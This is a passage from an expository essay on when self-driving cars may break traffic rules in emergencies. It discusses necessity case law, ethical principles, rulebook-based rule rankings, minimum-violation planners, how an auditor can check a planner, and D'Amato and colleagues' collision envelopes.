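A judge's remark that no citizen should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code" comes from *People v. Morris* (1987), which has been described as a case of reckless driving on the way to a hospital. In fact, Ronald Morris had heard that there was a medical emergency at his home, believed that his girlfriend was having a miscarriage, and rode his motorcycle recklessly. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California upheld his conviction, ruling that a reckless driver cannot plead necessity when the person who needs medical help is not in the vehicle. Morris could have telephoned for an ambulance, whose lights and siren would have warned everyone else on the road. The quoted remark is an aside about drivers and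 passengers with medical emergencies of their own, who the judges thought should be able to raise the defence.

D'Amato and colleagues cite *Leming v. Texas* (2016) for the statement that a driver may leave the lane, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But the judges in that case split four to four on how to read the lane statute, and a Texas Court of Appeals later noted that the lead opinion was not binding. The Court of Criminal Appeals of Texas settled the question in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin* (2022), holding that a driver breaks the lane rule only by leaving the lane unsafely. A rear tyre of Hardin's truck had crossed a lane divider for a few seconds at night, with no other vehicle at risk.

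In Texas, then, a self-driving car that moves safely around a cyclist needs no emergency exception to that rule. *Hardin* doesn't help much with a solid centre line, because the line in that case divided lanes going the same way. The decision also binds only Texas courts. Developers will often find no ruling for the state they operate in, since very few traffic violations reach an appeal court.

### Rules with exceptions and rules without

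Many traffic rules already include exceptions for emergencies. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state codes, bans stopping in an intersection except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. Driving on a footpath is an offence in Britain, but Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a court cannot convict a driver who proves that the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency".

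An older California rule on ambulances has conditions that a machine could check more easily. The California Supreme Court explained that an ambulance could pass a red light if it sounded its siren, showed a red warning light, was answering an emergency call and took due care. Whether the call counted as an emergency depended on what the driver had been told, not on what the crew found when they arrived. An investigator could confirm most of these conditions from a log.

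Other rules are absolute. To convict an ordinary British driver of speeding, the prosecution only has to prove the speed, not the driver's intentions. A Florida court found that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a traffic stop. People tolerate such rules because police seldom see minor breaches and often let them go. As Reed and colleagues observe, a self-driving car records its own speed, so every breach is documented. Because its developer cannot count on leniency, an exception to an absolute rule needs either the necessity defence or a change in the law.

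A developer can more easily justify breaking a traffic rule when the law includes a written exception, because the legislature has already accepted that some emergencies outweigh the rule. The exception can still be vague. For example, very few British court decisions explain what a "like emergency" is, and somebody has to define the term before a car can act on it.

### When rules conflict with each other

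Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines how Dutch law handles conflicts between traffic rules. The Netherlands has a general traffic statute and, beneath it, detailed regulations that resolve many conflicts in advance. Traffic lights outrank priority signs, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions outrank both signs and rules. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. Lawyers resolve other conflicts using general principles, for example that a specific rule prevails over a general one and a statute over a regulation.

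Article 5 of the statute forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Because the statute outranks the regulations, Article 5 creates an unwritten exception to any detailed rule when following it would cause danger or obstruction. In principle, this exception is wider than Florida's defence, which requires a threat of significant harm. A Dutch driver stuck behind the double-parked van might argue that waiting there impedes traffic. Prakken, however, gives passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden as an example of driving that is illegal but socially acceptable.

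Sometimes only a court can settle which traffic rule takes priority. Dutch law has ordinary right-of-way rules, but it also requires drivers who are pulling out, turning or changing lanes to give way to everyone else. The legislation didn't specify which rule prevails, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the manoeuvring driver must give way. D'Amato and colleagues also say that Dutch case law allows a driver to run a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Prakken bases this exception on a general principle of Dutch criminal law, which permits a violation that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

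A programmer can store the rules together with their priorities, or convert the priorities into explicit exceptions beforehand. Prakken's example of a conversion starts with three rules:

- Keep to the rightmost lane.
- In a motorway traffic jam, there is no duty to keep to the rightmost lane.
- Follow the instructions of an authorised official.

After conversion, the rule on keeping right reads roughly "keep to the rightmost lane, unless there is a jam on the motorway or an official directs otherwise". Prakken favours this form for cars that do not reason about the law themselves. A designer who wants the car to take the fastest lane in a jam can then link that choice to a single rule that lists its exceptions, and an inspector can check the link. But neither the original nor the converted form helps a car recognise an emergency that isn't listed.

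### Four grounds for an exception

A developer who has to add exceptions beyond the written ones needs a principle for choosing them. Four principles have serious support, and they conflict most when saving one person would endanger another.

Noah Goodall proposed in 2014 that a car in a dilemma should minimise overall harm. Traffic rules exist largely to prevent injuries, so obeying one defeats its purpose when breaking it would leave fewer people hurt. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) shows that this idea translates directly into a cost function that measures expected damage to everyone.

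Goodall also described one of the best-known problems with this approach: a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise people for protecting themselves. A designer could leave helmets out of the formula, just as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner leaves out age and gender. But that planner still uses mass, and in the same crash it assigns less harm to someone in a heavy car than to someone in a light one. Other people's choice of vehicle would therefore still affect how much risk the planner puts on them. Leaving out mass too would make the harm estimate much less accurate.

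**A duty of care to each person.** Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes later worked with Ford researchers on the principles that D'Amato and colleagues published. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that a self-driving car owes a duty of care even to a driver who has run a red light in front of it. The car must brake and steer as hard as it can to avoid that driver, but without involving anyone who had no part in the conflict. People who follow the rules can then be confident that no self-driving car will steer into them to save someone else.

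The drawback is that the car will sometimes accept a much worse outcome. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however slight, so their car would hit a pedestrian at a deadly speed rather than scrape the side of an oncoming van. It would also reject a swerve that missed the van but entered the safety margin around it. They advise against an overly conservative margin because it takes away useful ways to escape. Following this advice would make the bad cases rarer but would not eliminate them.

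Gerdes's earlier work leads to the opposite answer. Gerdes and Thornton ranked collisions with pedestrians and cyclists as worse than collisions with vehicles, so their car would hit the van. Courts can also be more forgiving of people. Prakken describes a Dutch case in which a driver swerved to avoid a deer at night and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that he could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself.

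**A goal function set by legislators.** Reed and colleagues think that rules can never list every emergency and that a network can't learn the values behind the rules from examples of driving. They want elected governments to consult the public and then define an "ethical goal function", a formula for how much society values the possible results of a manoeuvre. The car would choose the action that scores best. Countries could adopt different versions, and cars would switch at the border. Having governments define the function would take the decision away from passengers and from manufacturers, who were never elected to make it. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger choose between altruistic, impartial and selfish settings, since somebody could die because a stranger had chosen the selfish one.

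When Reed and colleagues wrote, no legislature had produced such a function, and it is hard to see how one would debate it, because members would have to vote on the definition, units and weight of every term. Reed and colleagues suggest trying out candidate functions in simulation first, so that people can judge the resulting driving instead of the numbers. They also expect governments to revise the function after real incidents. This is probably the most workable form of the idea, although two cars with the same function could still behave very differently if their perception differed.

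A developer can also build a car that always obeys the traffic code and leave any changes to legislators. D'Amato and colleagues argue for this except when a collision is imminent. A fleet that obeys the code adapts as soon as lawmakers change it, so its cars slow down when a city lowers a speed limit. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with the regulator, in a process the public can follow.

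Strict obedience can also cause harm. A car that treats lane boundaries as absolute will stop behind an obstacle and add to the obstruction, as Gerdes and Thornton illustrate with simulations. In 2016 they favoured firm constraints against collisions and a more flexible weighing of traffic laws, much as human drivers do. If the rule has no exception for imminent collisions, a strictly compliant car will hit a pedestrian even when the next lane is empty. Defenders of strict compliance can answer that lawmakers should write the exception in advance, as Britain did for footpaths, but this works only for emergencies that lawmakers foresee.

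### Official positions on rule-breaking and unavoidable collisions

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to cover driverless cars. The act requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act does not mention the number of people at risk, which leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to spare five. A car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must go to a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor.

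According to Reed and colleagues, an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 recommended that automated vehicles should at least not increase physical harm to their users and other road users, compared with a suitable benchmark from conventional driving. The group also called for careful thought about when a car may break traffic rules. The benchmark limits the total harm a fleet may cause but doesn't determine whether any particular violation was justified.

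The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, asked more concrete questions in a consultation that began in 2018 and received 178 responses. Reed and colleagues report that most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children and people with impaired sight, hearing or mobility may be unable to get out of the way.

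Respondents also disagreed about speeding. Some would let a car exceed the limit for no more than 5 or 10 seconds, for instance to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic. Others replied that a car that needs to speed to finish overtaking should not have started, and that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. Nobody supported driving well above the limit, and respondents did not want cars to speed just because a passenger asked.

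### Four emergencies

The table applies three of the grounds to specific emergencies. The goal function has no column because its results would depend on what legislators put into it. The duty-of-care column uses D'Amato and colleagues' version, which covers only imminent collisions.

| Emergency | Least total harm | Duty of care | Strict compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a solid line to miss a pedestrian | Yes, if it lowers total expected injury | Yes, if it endangers nobody else | No, unless the code has an exception |
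| Mounting a pavement for an ambulance | Yes, if the patient gains more than others risk | No | Perhaps in Britain, under the footpath exception |
| Speeding with a dying passenger | Yes, if the time saved outweighs the added crash risk | No | No |
| Moving off when attackers surround the car | Depends on who is in the way | No, if it means breaking a rule | Only by a lawful route |

If a pedestrian is in the car's path and the opposite lane is empty, the case for crossing into that lane is overwhelming. The choice is disputed when another car is coming the other way. Suppose that braking in the lane leaves the pedestrian with a 60% chance of serious injury, while swerving spares the pedestrian but gives the oncoming driver a 10% chance of the same injury. Minimising total harm strongly favours swerving, but the duty of care forbids it. A developer has to choose between these answers before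 the car goes on the road, and should be able to tell a regulator which one it chose.

A car in a blocked street could let an ambulance past by putting two wheels on the pavement. Britain's footpath exception might cover this, since the purpose is to help save a life, but the Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for emergency vehicles. The necessity defence is weaker here because the car has no information about how ill the patient is or how many seconds it would save, and it may be able to drive on to the next gap instead. If a developer does include this exception, sensible limits based on the consultation responses would be walking pace and a pavement that the sensors can confirm is clear.

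The reasoning in *Morris* counts against speeding a dying passenger to hospital, although the aside in the decision seems to support it. Morris lost because he could have called for help. A robotaxi can usually do the same, and an ambulance crew can start treatment when they arrive. Speeding also saves less time than people tend to expect. Driving 10 kilometres at a steady 65 km/h instead of 50 km/h cuts the trip from 12 minutes to a little over 9. At the higher speed, the car has 69% more kinetic energy, and it has no siren to warn anyone.

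For most cities, the better design is a car that calls an ambulance, then waits where the crew can reach it or drives lawfully to a hospital, as the dispatcher advises. The case for speeding is stronger on an empty, remote road at night when the nearest ambulance is forty minutes away. Even then, someone would have to confirm the emergency, because passengers could fake one to save time.

If a planner refuses to drive towards people, attackers can trap the car by standing around it. When the car has a clear way out but would have to cross a solid line or pass a red light to take it, necessity fits well, because the harm is imminent, the police may not arrive in time, and the violation need not endanger anyone if the junction is clear. D'Amato and colleagues' exception would not apply, because an assault is not a collision, so a developer would have to extend it to violence against passengers.

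Driving off is much harder to justify when people block every way out. A human driver might plead self-defence, a separate ground that can permit force against an attacker. Under Gerdes's principle, the car still owes care to the person who created the danger, so it may not push through. A harm-minimising planner might push through, particularly if it gave less weight to the safety of those responsible, as Geisslinger and colleagues' formula allows. To apply that weight, it would have to distinguish attackers from protesters, bystanders and people trying to help. A mistake could kill someone who had done nothing wrong, so for now a developer can defend an exception for leaving through a clear gap, but not one for driving through a crowd.

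## Ranking rules so that an emergency can override a traffic law

A developer that has decided its car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a pedestrian can express that decision in the planner by ranking the rules. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line when that is the only way to avoid a collision, and engineers don't have to list every such situation. A ranking is also easier to read than a set of weights, although the order of the rules alone isn't enough to predict what the car will do.

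### Rulebooks

Much of the research on ranked rules builds on a method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method to specify how nuTonomy's cars should behave.

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, which is zero if the outcome complies fully and rises with the seriousness of the breach. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everybody else in the scene. Hard constraints can leave a planner with no candidates, but a rulebook never removes an outcome from consideration, so the car still picks the least bad option when all of them are bad.

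The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If the rule for a 45 km/h limit gives a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that has to speed gets the same score however much it speeds. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Under the second formula, four seconds of speeding score 20 if the car peaks at 50 km/h and 80 if it peaks at 65 km/h. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes hard even when it can't avoid the impact.

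The priorities turn these scores into an order of outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ does better:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

If a rulebook ranks all its rules in a single line, it orders outcomes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked against each other. Some outcomes are then unranked against each other too, and the planner may choose any of them. Censi and colleagues intended this so that a regulator could fix the priorities it cares about and leave the others to the manufacturer.

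They caution that their examples are simplified and are not the precise specification nuTonomy used, so an auditor can't learn from them how the company's cars ranked any particular pair of rules.

### Four ways past an obstacle

One of these examples resembles the case of the double-parked van. A car approaches an obstacle and can follow any of four trajectories. A score of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

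| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: cross the boundary and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: cross the boundary and pass more widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are between them, and neither is ranked above the other. Under this ranking, trajectories b, c and d are all better than stopping, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The ranking doesn't determine whether b is better than c.

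A developer can settle that by adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past in its lane. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings through the planner for nuTonomy's research car, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and got these two behaviours.

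The rank of the blockage rule matters just as much. If the obstacle fills the lane, so that b is impossible, and the developer has ranked lane keeping above blockage, the car waits until the obstacle is gone, as it would if the lane boundary were a hard constraint.

A ranking can also determine whom the car hits. In another test, the researchers gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then ranked a rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above a rule against collisions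 caused by others. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first collision. The first version resembles Goodall's principle of least total harm, and the second resembles the duty of care that Gerdes defends. An auditor could tell them apart by checking whether the rulebook has one collision rule or two.

### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

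Censi and colleagues define three operations that add detail to a rulebook and prove that none of them reverses a preference the rulebook already had. A country could therefore publish a basic rulebook, and a state or manufacturer could extend it.

Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no order between them, such as lane keeping and clearance. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one score, for instance by taking a sum with positive weights. Augmentation adds a new rule ranked below all existing ones.

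Aggregating rules brings weights back into the ranking. In a test of a lane change near a junction, the researchers merged a penalty for changing lanes too late with a penalty for turning sharply. The planned path depended on the weight they gave to turning, which an auditor would miss by reading only the order of the ranks.

Augmentation, which adds a new rule at the bottom of the list, is of little use for emergencies. For example, if the car can avoid blocking an ambulance only by leaving its lane, a new rule against blocking ambulances has no effect while it ranks below lane keeping. The developer has to insert the rule above lane keeping, which can reverse choices the old rulebook had settled. After adding an exception in this way, the developer should retest ordinary driving as well as the emergency.

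### A strict ranking compared with a weighted sum

Suppose that staying in the lane carries a collision risk of 0.01, and crossing the line for 3 seconds cuts it to 0.001. A planner with a weighted sum charges 1 for each second over the line and $W$ for a certain collision. Staying costs $0.01W$ and crossing costs $0.001W + 3$, so the car crosses only if

$$0.009\,W > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad W > 333.$$

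At a weight of 300, the car would stay in its lane and accept ten times the collision risk. A strict ranking that puts collision risk above lane keeping avoids this mistake, because it makes the car cross the lane line without relying on weights.

But the same ranking would send the car over the line for 60 seconds to cut the risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009. Under the weighted sum, it would do that only if $W$ were above 600,000. A planner's risk estimates are rarely accurate to one part in ten thousand, so the car might spend a minute on the wrong side of the road because of noise in its sensors. In a strict ranking, lane keeping counts only when two options tie on risk, and continuous risk estimates almost never tie exactly, so the rules below risk would hardly ever affect the choice.

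The original definition compares outcomes rather than their probabilities, so using risk as a score already goes beyond it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Both describe a weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic order as the case in which each rule has its own rank. A rulebook can mix the two, which is one way to avoid the 60-second crossing.

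### Thresholds, tolerances and grouped ranks

A threshold makes the collision rule ignore any risk below a set level. With a threshold of 0.002, the car still crosses for 3 seconds to escape a risk of 0.01. It doesn't cross for 60 seconds in the other case, because both risks count as zero and the lane-keeping rule determines the choice. The problem remains near the threshold, where the car would cross for 60 seconds to reduce the risk from 0.0021 to 0.0019. Setting the threshold is also an ethical choice, because it determines how much risk to a person the car will accept to obey a traffic rule.

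A tolerance treats two risks as equal if they are close enough. This can make the order circular, even though it seems more natural. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0005 and the car has three options.

| Option | Collision risk | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 30 s |
| B | 0.0014 | 15 s |
| C | 0.0018 | 0 s |

A and B count as tied on risk, so B wins because it spends less time over the line. B and C also count as tied, so C wins for the same reason. But A and C differ in risk by 0.0008, which is more than the tolerance, so A beats C, and every option loses to another.

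Engineers can break the circle by keeping only the options within 0.0005 of the lowest risk and choosing among those by the next rule. The car then keeps A and B and chooses B. Without A, it would keep B and C and choose C. Whether the car crosses the line now depends on an option it would not have taken, so an investigator would need a record of every option to explain the decision.

With grouped ranks, the developer puts several rules at the same level and weighs them against each other. The top level might contain only risks above 0.002, and the next level the remaining risk together with lane keeping. If a collision has a weight of 10,000 at that second level, the 60-second crossing adds 60 to the penalty for leaving the lane and takes 1 off the penalty for collision risk, so the car stays in its lane. The developer has to defend this weighting, but it applies only to small risks.

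Grouping rules also keeps a large rulebook manageable. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 (including one against scaring farm animals), divided into roughly a dozen groups.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, also ranks rules in groups, such as safety-critical rules, rules on road structure and passenger comfort. It lets the order of the groups change with the situation, and emergency vehicles are one of its examples. This suits emergencies better than a fixed order, but the car then needs a reliable trigger for switching.

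### Planners that compute with ranks

Applying a rule ranking to a fixed list of candidate trajectories takes little computation, because the software only has to compare scores. But the best trajectory on the list may be worse than one the planner never generated, so researchers have built the ranking into the search. In this method, called minimum-violation planning, the planner looks for the trajectory that breaks the rules least when the car can't obey them all, giving priority to the most important rules.

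*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) sorts rules into classes and ranks the classes from lowest to highest priority. The software first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule within the car's physical limits. If it finds none, it permits violations of the lowest class and tries again, then moves up through the higher classes. It compares two trajectories by the highest class each breaks, and then by the worst score within that class. Unlike a dictionary order, the comparison stops there, so two trajectories that tie on both measures count as equivalent even if one is much less comfortable.

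The researchers tested eight rules in three simulated scenes. In the third, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. The software stopped the car behind that vehicle, which broke only the lowest-ranked rule, on minimum speed. This was the best possible result under the ranking, but the researchers thought it might not be desirable. When they also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort, the car went round the vehicle. Ranking minimum speed above lane keeping would not be a good general solution, because the car would then leave its lane to avoid even a slight slowdown.

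Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a single cost function that gets closer to a strict ranking as one number grows. For $N$ rules, numbered from 0 for the most important, the cost is

$$f(x, \lambda) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{N-i}\, r_i(x).$$

Each rule has $\lambda$ times the weight of the rule below it, and the software raises $\lambda$ as it searches. When the rules cover only collision risk and seconds over the line, $\lambda$ has the same role as $W$ in the earlier example. The car makes the 3-second crossing once $\lambda$ passes 333 and the 60-second crossing once $\lambda$ passes 600,000. The planner is still using a weighted sum at any finite $\lambda$, so an auditor should ask what value $\lambda$ reaches.

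The rulebook ranks five rules, from highest to lowest priority: avoid collisions, stay in lanes that run in the car's direction, obey a 50 km/h limit, keep to the centre of the lane and make progress. In simulation, a jaywalker stepped into the road and froze. At 50 km/h the car could not stop in time, so it moved into the opposing lane, passed the pedestrian and returned. At 18 km/h it stopped in its lane. The car broke the lane rule only when braking was not enough, although the rulebook had no written exception for jaywalkers.

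The test was simple, however. The collision rule covered only the pedestrian, and the planner looked 1.5 seconds ahead, about 21 metres at 50 km/h. A real car would also have to check for oncoming traffic well beyond that distance. The researchers tried two versions of their search, and the one that better satisfied the rulebook drove closer to the pedestrian. Once the car is outside the required safety distance, the collision score is zero and the lower-ranked rules determine its path.

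Penlington and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that was meant to respect a hierarchy of rules. Both planners started with the car in the oncoming lane after overtaking. The earlier planner kept going straight because moving back would have broken another, less important rule. The new planner returned to the correct lane. A developer may therefore publish a sensible ranking but run a planner that doesn't follow it.

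Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that large values of $\lambda$ can make the computation unstable. With five rules and a $\lambda$ of 600,000, the largest weight is about $10^{23}$ times the smallest. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase any contribution from the car's progress unless the collision score was close to zero.

### A ranking that runs in real time

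Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, rank rules less strictly in exchange for faster computation. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, but they stress that this is research and not a production system. Their controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and multiplies the square of each violation by $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ or 1, respectively.

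Squaring the violations narrows the gap between tiers. The safety penalty is 1,000 times the regulatory one, but a regulatory violation only has to be about 32 times as large to incur the same penalty. The collision rule compares the square of the distance to another road user with the square of a 3-metre buffer. Coming one centimetre inside that buffer therefore incurs the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 1.9 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. This trade-off is probably reasonable, but a strict ranking would not allow it, and Hajieghrary and colleagues describe their method as a priority bias instead.

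The controller plans 3 seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second. In 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's public driving data, it took a median of 28 milliseconds per plan on a workstation. The slowest plan took 5.74 seconds, far too long for a moving car. With the solver limited to 90 milliseconds, the slowest plan took 104 milliseconds, and in 11.9% of cases the car used the best answer the solver had found when it reached the limit.

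The researchers scored its driving on 16 safety and regulatory rules. It complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. It did worse than the human on some rules, including speed limits, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. They then removed the tiers to test whether the ranking had helped.

| Penalties, from safety to efficiency | Difference from the human driver, in percentage points |
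|---|---|
| $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$, 1 | −0.04 |
| All about $10^4$ | −0.91 |
| All $10^8$ | −1.03 |

The ranked version did best on average, and making every penalty equally severe didn't help. But the 95% confidence interval for the ranked version, −1.07 to +0.52, includes both of the other averages. A separate test on 40 scenes also supports ranking, since compliance improved as the tiers moved further apart. Ranking plausibly helps, but these results don't establish by how much.

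### Ranked rules at sea

In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) base a planner on legal rules and test it on ships. Ships' collision regulations put avoiding a collision above the ordinary rules of encounter, which require one vessel to give way and the other to hold its course and speed. The regulations cover only pairs of vessels, so a ship that meets two others may have to hold course for one and turn for the other, and the regulations don't specify which duty comes first.

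The researchers therefore leave the two duties unranked. Each vessel then looks for a trajectory it could not improve on, given what the others do. A shipowner can add priorities and private goals, such as a shorter route, but these must rank below the legal duties or fill a gap in the law. The researchers prove that such additions can only narrow the set of lawful solutions. In an encounter of three vessels, 102 combinations of trajectories were lawful, and 17 remained once each vessel also tried to reach its goal efficiently.

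No vessels collided in seven simulated encounters involving up to four vessels each. The method would be harder to use on roads because the vessels exchange messages about proposed trajectories, which human drivers can't do, and each vessel commits to a complete trajectory before the encounter begins. The division of work between regulator and manufacturer would be easier to apply to roads.

### Who sets the order

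Censi and colleagues thought that human safety clearly belongs at the top and that every other priority is open to debate. They wanted national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public discussion. Manufacturers could decide the rest. Lercher and colleagues' method formalizes this division by letting a manufacturer fill gaps in the official ranking but not reverse it. The method also identifies the conflict if a regulator adds a priority that contradicts an existing one.

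*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four levels according to how strictly the law requires them. This helps a manufacturer adapt a car for another country, but it is a poor guide to which rules should take priority in an emergency. The paper's examples use "must" both for driving on the correct side of the road and for displaying a number plate, although breaking the first rule is far more dangerous.

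For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues showed people pairs of drives through 92 traffic scenarios, asked which they preferred, and scored each drive on 14 rules. A rulebook that experts had written beforehand predicted the answers reasonably well, though not as well as some statistical models fitted to the data. This suggests that a ranking of rules can capture much of what people prefer.

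This doesn't show that people want a strict ranking, because a weighted sum could produce the same answers for most pairs, just as different rewards can explain the same driving. To tell a strict ranking from a weighted sum, researchers would have to ask about extreme trades, such as a minute in the oncoming lane for a tiny reduction in risk. Agreement may also be weaker in emergencies, since the Law Commission's respondents were divided about mounting the pavement for an ambulance.

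### What an auditor can check

A published list that ranks safety first, traffic law second and comfort third leaves out most of what an auditor needs. The auditor should ask for the violation score used for each rule, any threshold below which that score counts as zero, and the weights within each group of rules. The auditor should also ask which priorities come from a regulator and which the manufacturer added.

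Some rules may be missing from the planner altogether. Hajieghrary and colleagues graded their controller on 25 rules, but 12 of them, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, have no term of their own in the controller. The controller still scored well on several of those 12, partly because they seldom applied in the test scenes.

Their controller also records how far it relaxes each rule in every plan. It relaxed the route-following rule in about 17% of steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9%, the collision-distance rule in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. The researchers present this as the intended order, with the low-priority route rule relaxed most often. But the controller puts the route rule in the same tier as speed limits and traffic lights, and it relaxed both safety rules, road edge and collision distance, more often than the speed limit. An auditor can use these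 records to compare the stated order with what the planner did.

An auditor can also test a single drive against the ranking. Xiao and colleagues' software takes a recorded trajectory and fails it if it can find another that breaks the rules less. In the scene with the parked vehicle, a trajectory drawn by hand failed because it came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, with a violation score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternative kept its distance but was much slower, scoring 0.742 on the minimum-speed rule. The researchers recognise that failing a trajectory over a tiny improvement could produce too many failures, and suggest a "provisional pass" followed by a closer look.

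Lercher and colleagues' audit checks whether a violation was forced. It holds the other vessels' movements fixed and examines the alternatives available to the vessel that broke the rule. The violation is forced if every alternative that does better on that rule does worse on another rule that ranks higher or has no fixed order relative to it. All 13 violations in their solutions to the seven encounters were forced. In four further tests, one vessel ignored the law and sailed straight for its goal. The audit identified that vessel in three of them. In the fourth, the law required the vessel to hold its course anyway, so it had done nothing unlawful.

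The same audit could examine a car that crossed a solid line, but the result would depend on how complete the ranking is. If it doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, squeezing past the van and crossing the line both count as forced, and the auditor can't object to either. The result also depends on the list of alternatives, which in one of the encounters held 41 trajectories for each vessel. If a car's planner never generated the lawful way past an obstacle, crossing the line would wrongly look forced, so the auditor should supply the alternatives rather than use the planner's list.

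## Defining when an exception switches on and off

A ranking of rules can put avoiding a collision above staying in the lane, but the planner still needs a measurable test for when a collision is about to happen, limits on what the car may do during the exception, and a condition that ends it. D'Amato and colleagues' proposal specifies all three in enough detail for an engineer to implement them.

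### Principles and envelopes

D'Amato and colleagues start from the legal defence of necessity and set out four principles. Principle 0 is the strict duty of care to every road user. Principle 1 is the emergency exception. The car may set aside a traffic rule only if

- this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe,
- no manoeuvre within the traffic rules would avoid the collision,
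- the software predicts greater harm from obeying the rule, and
- the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anybody else.

Principles 2A and 2B cover all other driving. Principle 2A requires the car to obey every explicit rule, so it may not exceed the speed limit to finish a lane change. Principle 2B allows a developer to interpret wording such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so" in favour of keeping traffic moving, as long as the risk stays reasonable. Passing a double-parked van can fall under 2B, in which case it doesn't require an emergency.

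Three envelopes around the car make the principles measurable. When another road user enters the comfort envelope, the car may have to brake or steer in a way passengers dislike. The duty-of-care envelope marks the smallest acceptable distance from others, which varies with speed, road surface, weather and the kind of road user. The collision envelope begins at the car's bodywork and may include a small buffer for sensor error.

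A predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision, but a breach of the duty-of-care envelope alone does not. Being too close to a cyclist therefore does not by itself permit a car to cross a solid line.

Enlarging these two envelopes has opposite effects. A larger collision envelope makes the software predict more collisions, so the exception becomes available more often. A larger duty-of-care envelope leaves the car with fewer escape routes, because the car may not bring anyone new inside that envelope. If a developer says it has "added a safety margin", an inspector should ask which envelope it enlarged.

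### Four operating conditions

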